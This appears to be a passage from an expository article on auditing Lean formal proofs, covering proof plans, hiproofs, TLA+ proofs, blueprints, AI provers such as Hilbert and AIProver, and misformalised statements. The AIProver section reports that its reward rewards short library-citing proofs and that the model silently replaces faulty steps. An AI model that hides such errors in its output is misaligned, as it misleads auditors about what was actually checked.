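Lean correctly accepts this too. Since *n*! is at least *n*, the number *n*! + 1 is greater than *n*, and by hypothesis it is prime. The conclusion is also true, so a reader who already knows the theorem has no reason to be suspicious. A quick test of the lemma on small numbers can also miss the error, because *m* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 2, 2, 3 and 7, all prime, but *m* = 4 gives 25, which is not.

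The error comes to light only at the level of the subproof. Nobody can prove the lemma, and Lean can prove its negation from the single case *m* = 4:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ m : ℕ, (m.factorial + 1).Prime :=
  fun h => absurd (h 4) (by norm_num [Nat.factorial])
```

Stating the lemma separately with a `sorry` would not expose the error either, because the axiom report would look the same if the lemma were true but not yet proved.

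A successful composition check is therefore weak evidence while any lemma is in doubt. Anything follows from a false statement, so an equally valid plan could use the hypothesis of `bad_plan` to prove that there are only finitely many primes. Someone auditing an unfinished proof should probably start with the least plausible lemma.

In the opposite failure, the lemmas are true but too weak. If `hB` supplied only *n* ≤ *p*, Lean would reject the last line of `plan`.

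### Plans that predict a proof

The first computer-made proof plans had looser connections than this. Alan Bundy's 1988 paper *The Use of Explicit Plans to Guide Inductive Proofs* proposed that an automatic prover should choose a strategy for the whole proof instead of searching one inference at a time. The prover builds this strategy from methods, each of which describes a tactic by the form of goal it applies to, any further preconditions, and the effects it should have on the goal. The prover can chain methods when the effects of one satisfy the preconditions of the next.

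Bundy's main example is the proof by induction that *x* + (*y* + *z*) = (*x* + *y*) + *z*. Write *s*(*x*) for the number after *x*. The definition of addition says that 0 + *y* = *y* and *s*(*x*) + *y* = *s*(*x* + *y*). In the induction step, one assumes the equation for *x* and has to prove

$$s(x) + (y + z) = (s(x) + y) + z.$$

A method called ripple-out applies the definition three times, moving each *s* to the outside:

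$$s(x + (y + z)) = s((x + y) + z).$$

The expressions inside the brackets are now the two sides of the assumed equation, which the next method requires to substitute one for the other and finish. Many proofs by induction follow the same pattern, so they can share one plan.

For each method, Bundy wrote down a formula stating that if the goal meets the preconditions and the tactic succeeds, then the effects hold. The second condition is needed because a tactic can fail on a goal that meets its preconditions. For example, a more general version of ripple-out can deal with "*s*(*x*) × *y* is even" by expanding the product and using a rule about sums. "*s*(*x*) is even" also meets the preconditions, but the tactic fails on it because the definition of "even" goes up in twos and has no rule for a single *s*. Bundy considered making the preconditions strict enough to guarantee success, but objected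 that this would amount to running the tactic unofficially beforehand. A plan of this sort is therefore a well-founded prediction that a proof exists, and the tactics still have to produce the proof.

As Bundy later explained in *A Critique of Proof Planning*, the original hope was to finish a plan in advance and then unpack it into a formal proof with little or no search. In practice, a method's preconditions often depended on details of the goal that were unknown until the earlier tactics had run, so planners had to alternate between planning and proving.

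They could also repair a plan when a step failed, sometimes by changing one of its statements. Bundy gives the example of two programs that reverse a list. The simple one is `rev`. The faster one, `qrev`, takes a second list and puts the reversed items in front of it. The claim that `rev(k)` equals `qrev(k, nil)`, where `nil` is the empty list, is hard to prove by induction. The planner's repair program replaces it with a more general claim, that `rev(k)` followed by any list *l* equals `qrev(k, l)`, and the induction then works. This repair is sensible, and mathematicians often do the same, but it changes the statement at a node of the plan, so anyone who had approved the old plan has to run the composition check again.

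### Nested proofs and flat proofs

OMEGA, a proof system of the 1990s and 2000s, adopted Bundy's methods (Meier, 2004, *The Proof Planners of OMEGA*). Its designers kept the plan and the detailed proof in a single data structure, the PDS. A statement in the PDS could have several justifications at once, such as a planning method and the longer series of steps that method expanded into. A user could therefore move between levels of detail without losing the connection between them. According to *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (2025), OMEGA used another program, Proverb, to write the proof in natural language at a level of abstraction the user selected.

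*Hiproofs*, by Denney, Power and Tourlas, defines nested proofs independently of any particular system. A hiproof, short for hierarchical proof, consists of boxes labelled with the names of tactics. The boxes inside a box show how its tactic worked. An arrow from one box to another means that the second tactic was applied to a goal the first left open.

One of their examples is the theorem "if *A*, then *A* and *x* = *x*". Working backwards from the goal, the proof has four inferences:

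1. Assume *A*, which leaves the goal "*A* and *x* = *x*".
2. Split this into the goals *A* and *x* = *x*.
3. Close the goal *A* with the assumption.
4. Close the goal *x* = *x*, because everything equals itself.

Many provers have a command, `Intros`, that carries out steps like 1 and 2 together, so we can draw a box around those two. A stronger tactic might call `Intros` and then search for assumptions to use, and its box would contain the `Intros` box. To recover the flat proof, which Denney and colleagues call the skeleton, we delete every box that contains other boxes and reconnect the arrows between those that remain. Here the skeleton is the tree of four inferences, whichever boxes we drew.

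A drawing must follow certain rules to be a hiproof. For example, an arrow from outside a box may not end at something in the middle of it, and each box must have a single starting point inside. These rules ensure that a reader can close any box and treat it as one step. Two quite different hiproofs can still have the same skeleton, so a formal proof doesn't determine its own plan, and somebody has to choose the grouping.

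Aspinall, Denney and Lüth, in *Tactics for Hierarchical Proof*, added a test of whether a hiproof describes a real proof. They write *s* ⊢ *g* → *g*′ when the hiproof *s* reduces the list of goals *g* to the list *g*′. A complete proof reduces the theorem to an empty list. The rule for doing one thing after another is

$$\frac{s_1 \vdash g_1 \to g \qquad s_2 \vdash g \to g_2}{s_1 ; s_2 \vdash g_1 \to g_2}$$

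The same list *g* appears twice above the line, so the goals that *s*₁ leaves open must be exactly those that *s*₂ takes over. The rule for putting a label *l* on a box is more lenient:

$$\frac{s \vdash \gamma \to g}{[l]\,s \vdash \gamma \to g}$$

The validity of a hiproof does not depend on its labels. One could write "induction" on a box that contains no induction, and the validity test would still succeed. An audit should therefore focus on the goals that enter and leave a box and treat its label only as a hint.

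### Recording the levels in HOL Light

Hiproofs are of little use to an auditor unless a working proof assistant can produce them. Aspinall and colleagues point out that most systems lose the explicit connections between the author's tactics and the low-level inferences after checking a proof. By default, HOL Light doesn't even keep the inferences. Obua, Adams and Aspinall built two tools to record hiproofs in it, described in *Capturing Hiproofs in HOL Light* (2013).

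The first tool, Tactician, puts a wrapper around each tactic and gives every goal an identity number. The wrapper removes the number, runs the original tactic, numbers the goals that come out, and adds the step to a tree. About 20 wrappers cover the common forms of tactic. The tree has the same level of detail as the author's script and omits the inferences underneath. A few tactics that take functions as arguments are hard to wrap this way, so a file of several hundred lines typically needs editing by hand in one or two places.

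The other tool, HipCam, modifies the kernel so that every theorem carries its own hiproof. Existing scripts run unchanged, and an extra command draws a labelled box around any rule or tactic. Recording hiproofs takes much more memory. Obua and colleagues tried it on the Jordan curve theorem, which states that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. With the standard inference rules collapsed into single steps, the time rose from 31 to 45 minutes and the memory from 0.4 to 6.5 GB. With every inference recorded, their 16 GB laptop ran out of memory.

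The recordings were accurate, but Obua and colleagues found the automatically generated hiproof of the Jordan curve theorem "not very illuminating" because it contained too little hierarchy. They had no good way to separate the steps that convey the proof's meaning from those that exist for technical reasons. The freedom in choosing boxes becomes a practical problem here. A program can record which inferences each tactic produced, but it can record a plan only if the author wrote one.

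### Making the author write the plan

Lamport's hierarchical proofs avoid this problem, because the author has to state the intermediate claims. They later became the basis of the proof language of TLA+, a formal language for describing computer systems. Cousineau, Doligez and colleagues (2012), in *TLA+ Proofs*, demonstrate the language on Peterson's algorithm, which stops two processes from entering a critical section of their programs at the same time. The top level of the proof uses a property of the system's state called *Inv* and has four steps:

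- ⟨1⟩1: *Inv* holds at the start.
- ⟨1⟩2: If *Inv* holds, it still holds after any move of the system.
- ⟨1⟩3: Whenever *Inv* holds, the two processes are not both in the critical section.
- ⟨1⟩4: QED.

Proving the QED step checks that the theorem follows from the steps above it, and authors usually write this proof before the others. Every other step has either a short proof that names the facts and definitions to use, or a further level of steps with its own QED. A program called the proof manager turns each short proof into a separate task for automatic provers. If the provers fail, the author splits the step. One prover proved ⟨1⟩2 in a few seconds without splitting, while two others succeeded only after the authors added two more levels. The right level of detail therefore depends on the strength of the prover as well as on the reader.

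Because the tasks are independent, an author can do them in any order and begin with the part most likely to be wrong. Independence also makes revisions faster. Lamport once spent several weeks on a safety proof for a more complicated algorithm and later had to change the algorithm. The system had already proved about three quarters of the tasks in the new proof, and the revision took a day and a half. *The TLA+ Toolbox* (Kuppe, Lamport and Ricketts, 2019) describes an editor that colours proved steps green and failed ones red, hides the levels a reader doesn't want, and can split a step according to its logical form.

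The published proof of Peterson's algorithm has a gap at the top level. The theorem says that the processes are *always* kept apart, but the software could not yet reason about time in 2012, so Cousineau and colleagues omitted the proof of the top QED step. The provers checked steps ⟨1⟩1 to ⟨1⟩3 completely, but the reader has to supply the composition check that joins them. That check is easy here. In a larger proof, an auditor who looked only at the green steps could miss that nobody had checked how they fit together.

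Isar, the structured proof language of Isabelle, works similarly. The author states an intermediate claim with `have`, settles the current goal with `show`, and puts each case of an induction or case distinction in its own block. Cousineau and colleagues acknowledged that Isar proofs are also hierarchical, but in 2012 they knew of no other system that used the hierarchy to help people read proofs and check steps in any order. Lean also has `have`, so the plan of the prime-number proof could also be written as a Lean script with two `have` lines, each ending in `sorry` until someone proves it.

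### Blueprints and links by label

Large Lean projects often start from a plan in prose. A blueprint is a document, written in the typesetting language LaTeX, that divides an informal proof into definitions and lemmas and links each one to a declaration in Lean. An entry for Lemma B might look like this:

```latex
\begin{lemma}\label{lem:B}\lean{lemma_B}\leanok
  Every prime factor of $n!+1$ is greater than $n$.
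\end{lemma}
```

In Patrick Massot's blueprint software, the tag `\lean` gives the name of a statement's Lean declaration, and `\leanok` marks the statement as formalised. In the proof of the main theorem, `\uses{lem:A, lem:B}` records that the proof depends on lemmas A and B. The software turns these tags into a coloured graph that shows contributors which lemmas still need work.

The graph resembles the plans that Sonoda and colleagues define, but its nodes contain sentences, and a person typed the links. If someone changes the sentence in the example to "The number *n*! + 1 is always prime" and leaves the tags alone, the document still compiles, the link still leads to `lemma_B`, and the node keeps its colour. Software can easily confirm that a declaration called `lemma_B` exists, but somebody has to understand both the declaration and the sentence to discover that they no longer match.

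The same thing can happen even when the prose was written carefully, if a contributor adds a hypothesis to the Lean lemma and forgets to update the blueprint. The list of dependencies can also be wrong, either omitting a lemma that the Lean proof cites or including one that it doesn't use. This error is less serious because a program can recompute the dependencies from the Lean files.

A formal interface cannot go out of date in this way. If someone weakens `lemma_B` so that it gives only *n* ≤ *p*, then `prime_above'` stops compiling, because the kernel compares the lemma's whole statement with the hypothesis of `plan`. That statement may still not be what the author meant, but the plan and the subproof use the same one. Flyspeck's hand translation from Isabelle into HOL Light lacked this protection, so that link was no safer than one in a blueprint, even though both sides were formal.

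### Can a machine connect the levels as an expert does?

In *Proofs, proofs, and proofs* (2010), Manfred Kerber observed that a mathematician who knows a theorem well can explain its proof at several levels: the gist for another expert, a plan for a less proficient reader, and every detail for a checker with little knowledge of the field. A system with a deep knowledge of proofs could link these levels. Kerber thought this looked "AI-hard", meaning roughly as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

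Several points in the paper support that judgement. A proof has to convince a particular reader, and how much detail it needs depends on what that reader knows. Kerber quotes the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who pointed out that people can't see at a glance even that 91 × 79 = 7189, although it follows from the definitions alone. Mathematicians also invent new methods of proof and use them without reducing them to logic, so a fixed catalogue of methods will never cover all the plans they write. Bundy had similarly conceded that hard theorems may need patterns of reasoning that no existing proof-planning method captures. Kerber also warns that a high-level check may wrongly succeed when the mistake lies deeper, as happened with the claim that *n*! + 1 is always prime.

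Part of this task is now feasible. AI provers routinely propose lemmas or a sketch and then search for the subproofs, as Sonoda and colleagues describe, and machine-written formal proofs run to millions of lines. Kerber may still have been right about the difficulty, since systems that can settle famous open problems are arguably close to what people in 2010 meant by the "AI" in "AI-hard". But checking a link between formal statements never required intelligence, because the kernel does it by comparing types.

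The upward step, from a detailed proof to a plan that a person finds helpful, is harder to assess. *Proof Assistants for Teaching* describes another tool by Massot, which converts a Lean proof into an interactive text where the reader can expand or collapse any argument. This works well if the Lean proof already has a sensible structure. If it doesn't, a person or program has to invent one, as with the Jordan curve theorem. An AI model can propose a structure, and an auditor can test it by stating each of its claims in Lean and running both checks. If both pass, the plan is a correct proof, but whether it is a good explanation depends on the reader, as Kerber said.

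A mathematician's summary of a proof describes the same argument as the full proof, but a current system's summary doesn't always. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Lean code published with it appear to contain different arguments. If OpenAI had stated the paper's lemmas in Lean and built the formal proof on them, any lemma without a Lean proof would have shown up as a missing subproof.

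## How do AI provers split a theorem into subproofs, and does that help an auditor?

AI provers split theorems because short proofs are easier to find than long ones. The split gives an auditor a set of intermediate statements that Lean has checked. How much these help a reader depends on how they were chosen, since statements picked to make the search easier need not follow the ideas of the proof.

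Every tactic proof involves some splitting. In Lean, a tactic turns the current goal into a list of goals that should be simpler, and the user continues until none are left (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*). Later systems split proofs at the level of a plan. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used the language model Codex to write a proof sketch in Isabelle, and Isabelle's automatic proof search, Sledgehammer, filled in the steps. If a step was too hard for Sledgehammer, the system could not split it further. POETRY, the system in *Proving Theorems Recursively* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2024), removed this limit by splitting problems recursively.

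### Hilbert's algorithm

Hilbert (*HILBERT*, Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of language model. The reasoner is a general-purpose model that is good at informal mathematics but unreliable at writing long Lean proofs. The prover is a smaller model trained to write Lean proofs. Given a formal statement, Hilbert proceeds as follows.

1. The prover makes four attempts at the whole theorem. If Lean accepts one, the job is done.
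2. Otherwise, the reasoner searches Mathlib for useful theorems and writes a detailed informal proof. It turns this into a Lean outline in which every intermediate claim is a `have` line ending in `sorry`. Lean checks the outline, and the reasoner corrects any errors.
3. The reasoner restates each claim as a separate theorem with the hypotheses it needs.
4. The reasoner replaces each `sorry` in the outline with a reference to the matching theorem. Lean checks the result while the new theorems are still unproved.
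5. The prover makes four attempts at each new theorem. If they all fail, the reasoner judges whether the statement is true and provable. If it finds a fault, Hilbert revises the outline.
6. If the statement seems fine, the reasoner tries to write a short proof, using Lean's error messages to correct it. It abandons a failed proof of more than 30 lines, because that length suggests the claim needs splitting.
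7. Any theorem that is still unproved goes back to step 2 as a problem of its own, up to five levels deep.
8. When every piece has a proof, Hilbert joins the proofs to the outline from step 4.

A current prover would not need to split the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, but an outline for it could look like this:

```lean
theorem prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime := by
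  have hA : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n.factorial + 1 := by sorry
  have hB : ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → p ∣ n.factorial + 1 → n < p := by sorry
  obtain ⟨p, hp, h⟩ := hA
  exact ⟨p, hB p hp h, hp⟩
```

In step 4, the first `by sorry` becomes `lemma_A n` and the second becomes `lemma_B n`. This step is the composition check, and the later steps supply the subproofs.

An outline that relies on a false lemma, such as "*m*! + 1 is always prime", passes step 4, so Hilbert needs the reasoner to check for false claims in step 5. According to Varambally and colleagues, this check also often catches missing hypotheses and problems caused by unexpected behaviour in Lean's number types, such as 3 − 5 being defined as 0 when both are natural numbers. If the reasoner approves a false claim, Hilbert wastes time trying to prove it, and if the reasoner rejects a true one, Hilbert rewrites a good outline. Neither mistake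 can make Lean accept a false theorem, so an auditor doesn't have to trust the reasoner.

### How much does splitting help the prover?

Varambally and colleagues tested Hilbert on two sets of competition problems stated in Lean. The test part of miniF2F has 244 school-level problems, and PutnamBench had 660 undergraduate problems at the time. Both Hilbert rows in the table use Goedel-Prover-V2 as the prover. Unlike Hilbert, Delta Prover (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a general model without a specialist prover. The model splits the problem using a small purpose-built language and repairs its proofs with Lean's feedback.

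| System | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, 4 attempts | 74.6% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 alone, correcting its own errors over many attempts | 92.6% | 13.4% |
| Hilbert, with gpt-oss-120b as reasoner | 90.8% | 13.3% |
| Hilbert, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoner | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, 16,384 attempts | 49.1% | – |
| Delta Prover, 16,384 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9% | – |

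With the weaker reasoner, Hilbert did no better than the prover alone with many attempts. Splitting seems to help only when the model that chooses the pieces is good at mathematics. Delta Prover's result also suggests this, since splitting and repair together nearly doubled what Gemini could solve on a similar budget. The two scores don't show how much each contributed.

Hilbert's score on miniF2F rose from 75 per cent without splitting to 98.4 per cent with two levels and 98.7 per cent with three. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because the 75 per cent comes from only four attempts by the prover. Searching Mathlib had a smaller effect on the score, which was 97.9 per cent without the search. However, it cut the average number of calls to the reasoner from 862 to 548 on problems that needed splitting. With this pair of models, the most tokens (word fragments)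 used on any problem was 22.8 million. No model could have handled that much text at once, but each call dealt with only one piece.

Neither benchmark is a useful test of the leading systems in late 2026. Even in 2025, Hilbert missed only two miniF2F problems, and another system, Seed Prover, scored 99.6 per cent. More of PutnamBench remained unsolved, but its competition problems are far easier than the research problems that AI systems have solved since.

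### The theorem on flat and hierarchical provers

Sonoda and colleagues give a mathematical reason why splitting could help a prover that learns from examples. They compare two learners trained on the same successful proofs from a "teacher", such as an earlier prover. These proofs are fully unfolded, so they repeat a lemma's proof at every use. The flat learner imitates them, while the hierarchical learner tries to recover a plan in which each lemma occurs once. When the hierarchical learner later searches for a proof, it stores each lemma it proves and reuses it.

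In the model, a search is a series of decisions. At each one, the prover looks at the open goals, ranks the possible moves and shortlists the best *k*. The checker determines exactly what each move does. The main assumption is that the search succeeds if the teacher's move is on the shortlist at every decision.

Long proofs are then risky. If the learner omits the right move 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one omission is at most 10 per cent over ten decisions, but this limit rises to 31 per cent over 31. For a flat learner whose training proofs have *L* decisions on average, the theorem gives

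$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1 - L\,(\eta + c\,e^{p}).$$

Here *η* is the probability that the teacher makes a move outside its *k* most likely moves, and *e* measures how badly the learner predicts the teacher. The constants *c* and *p*, with *p* between 0 and 1, depend on how clearly the teacher prefers its *k*th choice to the next one. The hierarchical learner has a similar bound, with separate terms for decisions about the plan, for decisions inside the lemmas, and for the chance that the learner's proposed plan doesn't cover the teacher's.

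Extra training data reduces *e* but has no effect on *η*. Suppose *e* shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−γ</sup>, where *N* is the number of training proofs. If *η* is small enough, the bound guarantees a failure rate below *δ* once *N* reaches roughly (*L*/*δ*)<sup>1/(*pγ*)</sup>. When the constants for the two learners are comparable, the numbers of proofs they need, according to these bounds, satisfy

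$$\frac{N_{\text{flat}}}{N_{\text{hier}}} \gtrsim \left(\frac{L_{\text{flat}}}{L_{\text{hier}}}\right)^{1/(p\gamma)}.$$

In the earlier example of "(*B* and *B*) and (*B* and *B*)", the unfolded proof has 31 decisions. Sonoda and colleagues count ten for the hierarchical version: seven for the chain of implications that proves *B*, and one to complete each of the plan's three nodes. If *p* and *γ* are both ½, the exponent is 4, and the flat learner's estimate is about 92 times as large (3.1⁴). The gap grows exponentially with each further doubling of the theorem.

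This result assumes that successful proofs often reuse the same lemmas and that the learner can predict a suitable plan from the theorem alone. The second assumption is demanding, because finding the right lemmas is often the hard part of mathematics. The result also compares only upper bounds on the data each learner needs, and the flat learner might need far less than its bound. A flat prover that recognised goals it had already solved could avoid the duplication altogether.

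The paper has no experiments on real provers, and Hilbert's scores don't test the theorem because Hilbert combines already trained models, while the theorem is about how much training data a learner needs. Hilbert's improvement with depth could also come from making each problem smaller, even if it never used a lemma twice.

### Subgoals that suit the prover

Hilbert makes each subgoal a separate theorem, so an auditor can read or recheck it on its own. Its reasoner can also leave out premises that a subgoal doesn't need, which makes it easier to see what the subgoal depends on.

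The subgoals themselves may be less helpful. Hilbert's prompt asks the reasoner for claims that one to three basic tactics can prove, tells it to include every step, and forbids nesting one claim inside another. For the infinitude of primes, an outline of this kind might contain these claims:

- *n*! is greater than 0.
- *n*! + 1 is not 1.
- Some prime *p* divides *n*! + 1.
- If *p* is at most *n*, then *p* divides *n*!.
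- If *p* divides both *n*! and *n*! + 1, then *p* divides 1.
- *p* does not divide 1.

All six are correct and easy to prove, but the list doesn't show that the first two are bookkeeping or that the main idea is to consider *n*! + 1. A reader can work this out when the list has six lines, but probably couldn't if it had six thousand.

Recursion adds levels where the prover failed to prove a step directly. A tedious inequality may need three levels of splitting, while the central idea takes one line because Mathlib already has the theorem. A stronger prover would produce a proof of the same theorem with fewer levels. The reasoner's informal proof might be a better guide to the argument, but Hilbert can revise the outline several times afterwards and never checks that it still matches the informal proof.

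### Taking the subgoals from a written proof

AIProver, a system from October 2026, translates a theorem and its proof from ordinary language into Lean. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) set four requirements for the translation in *AIPROVER*.

| Requirement | Meaning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Type-correctness | Lean accepts the file. | Lean |
| Completeness | The proof contains no placeholder. | Lean |
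| Semantic correctness | The formal theorem states exactly what the source theorem states. | A judge |
| Proof faithfulness | The formal proof follows the source's strategy, including its lemmas, and adds no assumptions. | A judge |

The last requirement rules out proofs that an audit of the theorem alone would accept. Suppose the source is the factorial argument and the translation is:

```lean
theorem prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime :=
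  Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n + 1)
```

This is a complete proof of the right statement, but it just cites the result from Mathlib, so it would not reveal a mistake in the written argument.

AIProver consists of a 119-billion-parameter language model and a harness, the software that runs Lean for the model and controls when the model stops. It can work alone or as a helper for a general coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex. The coding agent checks proof faithfulness, so there is no such check when AIProver works alone.

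The agent first lists the definitions and lemmas in the source. It then uses AIProver to generate four translations of the whole problem and examines those that Lean accepts. Every lemma in the source must appear in the Lean file, and the main proof must use it where the source does. The Lean proof must also use the same method as the source, such as induction or contradiction. Automatic tactics may finish steps that the source also treats as routine, but a library theorem must not replace the whole argument.

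If no translation passes, the agent writes a skeleton in which each lemma from the source is a Lean statement ending in `sorry`. It keeps these statements fixed and sends AIProver a separate job for each missing proof. Each job includes the lemmas that the proof may assume. If a piece keeps failing, the agent splits it into smaller pieces by following the source's reasoning. Like Hilbert, the system splits a problem after a direct attempt fails, but its lemmas come from the written proof, so a reader of that proof should recognise them.

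### What AIProver's training rewards

The training of AIProver's own model did little to encourage faithful proofs. A complete proof earned at least 0.9 out of 1 if Lean accepted it and the formal theorem passed a test of equivalence to a reference version. The last 0.1 depended on how close the proof's length was to that of the reference proof. Length is a weak substitute for faithfulness, because a proof by a different method can be just as long.

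While improving the harness, Jana and colleagues presented the opposite behaviour as a good example. They told the coding agent doing this work about a run that had proved a hard theorem in 84 characters by citing the right library lemma, where the reference proof had 2,335. They described such an answer as "correct" and "often ideal". Their formula would give it a score of about 0.91.

The instructions for AIProver itself tell it to follow the written proof "where you can" and to prove a step some other way if it doesn't translate directly. This is sensible for getting a theorem proved, but a step may fail to translate because it is wrong. The model may then replace it with a correct one, leaving no trace of the error in the finished file. Jana and colleagues cite a benchmark, *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026), which found that such silent corrections are common.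 They do no harm if the auditor only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but they hide the errors an auditor needs to find when checking a paper's proof.

### What the scores measure

Jana and colleagues tested the system on 771 theorems with long proofs. They took 700 from the library of the proof assistant Mizar and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, a branch of logic. Claude Code had translated the formal Mizar text into ordinary language. Each system had four attempts per theorem, and its score is the share of theorems for which it produced a complete Lean proof of the right statement.

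| System | Alone | With AIProver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Codex | 34.1% | 62.4% |

AIProver on its own scored 36.7 per cent, and the model it started from scored 15.7 per cent in a simple harness. Jana and colleagues did not score whether a proof is faithful to its source, because they know of no reliable check and consider language models far less reliable at judging proofs than at judging theorems.

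Hilbert scored 3.9 per cent on the same test, but this understates its proving ability. Hilbert needs a formal statement to start from, and the model that supplied the statements got only 5.7 per cent of them right. Hilbert therefore proved about two thirds of the correctly stated theorems it received.

The scores also depend on models' judgement, because Lean can't compare a formal theorem with an English one. Two models compared each candidate with the English theorem and, if there was one, the Mizar original, and a candidate passed only if every verdict was favourable. For Claude Code with AIProver, Lean accepted at least one attempt at every theorem, but for about one theorem in five, no attempt passed both Lean's check and the judges'.

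### What the kernel can and cannot settle

A program can do part of the faithfulness check. Once the agent has settled on the lemma statements, the kernel can confirm that each has a proof, and AIProver's software reports whether a returned file still contains the statements word for word. The axiom report shows any new axioms. An extra hypothesis on a lemma is hard to exploit because the main proof has to prove the hypothesis before using the lemma.

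Another program could list the lemmas that the main proof cites, but a citation doesn't show that the argument needs the lemma:

```lean
theorem prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime := by
  have hA := lemma_A n
  have hB := lemma_B n
  exact Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n + 1)
```

This proof cites both lemmas but never uses them. Software can catch this crude case because `hA` and `hB` never occur again, but a proof could also use them pointlessly. Testing whether the theorem follows from the lemmas doesn't help either, because a theorem that is already provable follows from any list of lemmas. The kernel checks that a conclusion follows, but it cannot check whether two proofs are "the same argument".

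A person or a model therefore has to decide whether each Lean lemma matches its sentence in the source and whether the method is the same. Models make mistakes even on easier comparisons. While preparing training data, Jana and colleagues used a model to check whether formal theorems matched their English versions, and it accepted 10 of 70 whose conclusion was just "True". An auditor who doesn't want to rely on a model can compare the lemma statements with the source themselves, which is much less work than reading the proofs.

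## Is the checked theorem the one that was meant?

The kernel checks a proof term only against the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement matches the theorem the author meant, which exists only in prose or in somebody's head. A second formal version doesn't solve this, because somebody would still have to compare that version with the prose.

A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the informal theorem. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formalisation that Lean accepts but that means something else. The mistakes that cause it are often very small.

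### How a statement goes wrong

Functions in Lean return a value for every input, even where mathematicians would leave the result undefined. For natural numbers, 3 − 5 is therefore 0, and for real numbers 1/0 is 0. Lean accepts both of these:

```lean
example : ∃ x y : ℕ, x ≠ y ∧ x - 5 = 0 ∧ y - 5 = 0 := ⟨3, 5, by decide⟩
example : (1 : ℝ) / 0 = 0 := div_zero 1
```

The first line is the statement that the equation *x* − 5 = 0 has two different solutions. This is false in ordinary arithmetic but true in Lean, because 3 − 5 and 5 − 5 are both 0 there.

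Lean's convention that division by zero gives 0 sometimes forces a useful correction. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026) formalises the rule that if a measurement *y* equals *φθ*, then *θ* = *y*/*φ*. When *φ* is 0, *y*/*φ* is 0 in Lean whatever *θ* is, so the rule is false without the hypothesis *φ* ≠ 0.

In other cases the convention changes the meaning, and the change can go unnoticed. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) gives an example from a machine translation of a textbook. The textbook states that a nonempty set of real *n* × *n* matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, taking for granted that the matrices have inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but doesn't contain the identity.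 One of the three human reviewers and one of the two AI models that graded this translation still gave it 10 out of 10.

A second kind of failure is a hypothesis that nothing satisfies. Lean can prove that every prime divisible by 4 equals 7, because no prime is divisible by 4. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a case in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The formal version of one problem was meant to say that *N* is the smallest period of a sequence, so it required that no number below *N* be a period. But 0 counts as a period in Lean, since shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing. No positive *N* can therefore meet the requirement, and a prover can derive any conclusion from assuming that one does.

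Translators also leave cases out. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem that asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds. Its Lean version has only the inequality. Translators also add cases, as when "for all positive integers *n*" becomes "for all natural numbers *n*", which in Lean includes 0.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters just as much. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem about sets of numbers that requires a single constant *c* > 0 to work for every set *A* and every size *N*. The Lean version introduces *c* after *A* and *N*, so each set may have its own constant. The Lean version is therefore much weaker, although it contains the same symbols.

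The error may also be in a definition, where someone reading only the theorem will miss it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open problems. An early version contained this definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd:

```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

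Mathlib assigns a coefficient to every power of *x*, and above the polynomial's degree these coefficients are 0, which is even. So no polynomial satisfies the definition. The corrected version restricts *i* to values up to the degree.

Finally, an author can assume the hard part. A false premise such as "*n*! + 1 is always prime" is easy to spot when it appears as a hypothesis of the theorem, but a definition can hide it:

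```lean
structure Setup where
  n : ℕ
  h : (n.factorial + 1).Prime

theorem prime_above (S : Setup) : ∃ p : ℕ, S.n < p ∧ p.Prime :=
  ⟨S.n.factorial + 1, by have := S.n.self_le_factorial; omega, S.h⟩
```

A `Setup` is a number *n* packaged with a proof that *n*! + 1 is prime, so the theorem covers 3 but not 4. The theorem still seems to have no hypotheses, and its axiom report shows nothing unusual.

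An extra hypothesis does no harm if the proof never uses it. In 2025 the AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 in an online catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement contained an unintended hypothesis, but the proof didn't rely on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that, because of a separate fault, the statement was weaker than Erdős had intended. An auditor who finds one discrepancy should therefore keep checking for others.

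### Which definitions an auditor must read

The `Setup` example shows that reading the theorem is not enough. Reading every definition in a large project would take far too long, and most of them don't affect what the main theorem means. Yanahama and Sannai's tool, Lean Atlas, identifies the ones that do.

In Lean, a theorem's type is its statement and its value is its proof, while a definition's value is its body. Lean Atlas draws an arrow from each declaration to every other declaration it mentions, and records whether the mention is in the type or only in the value. It then follows the arrows from the theorem to be audited, skipping those that come only from a theorem's proof. The reading list is everything it reaches, plus every axiom.

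An auditor can safely skip proofs because they cannot change the meaning of a statement and the kernel has already checked them. The auditor still needs to see the bodies of definitions, because the type of `HasOddCoeffs`, for example, shows only that it is some property of polynomials.

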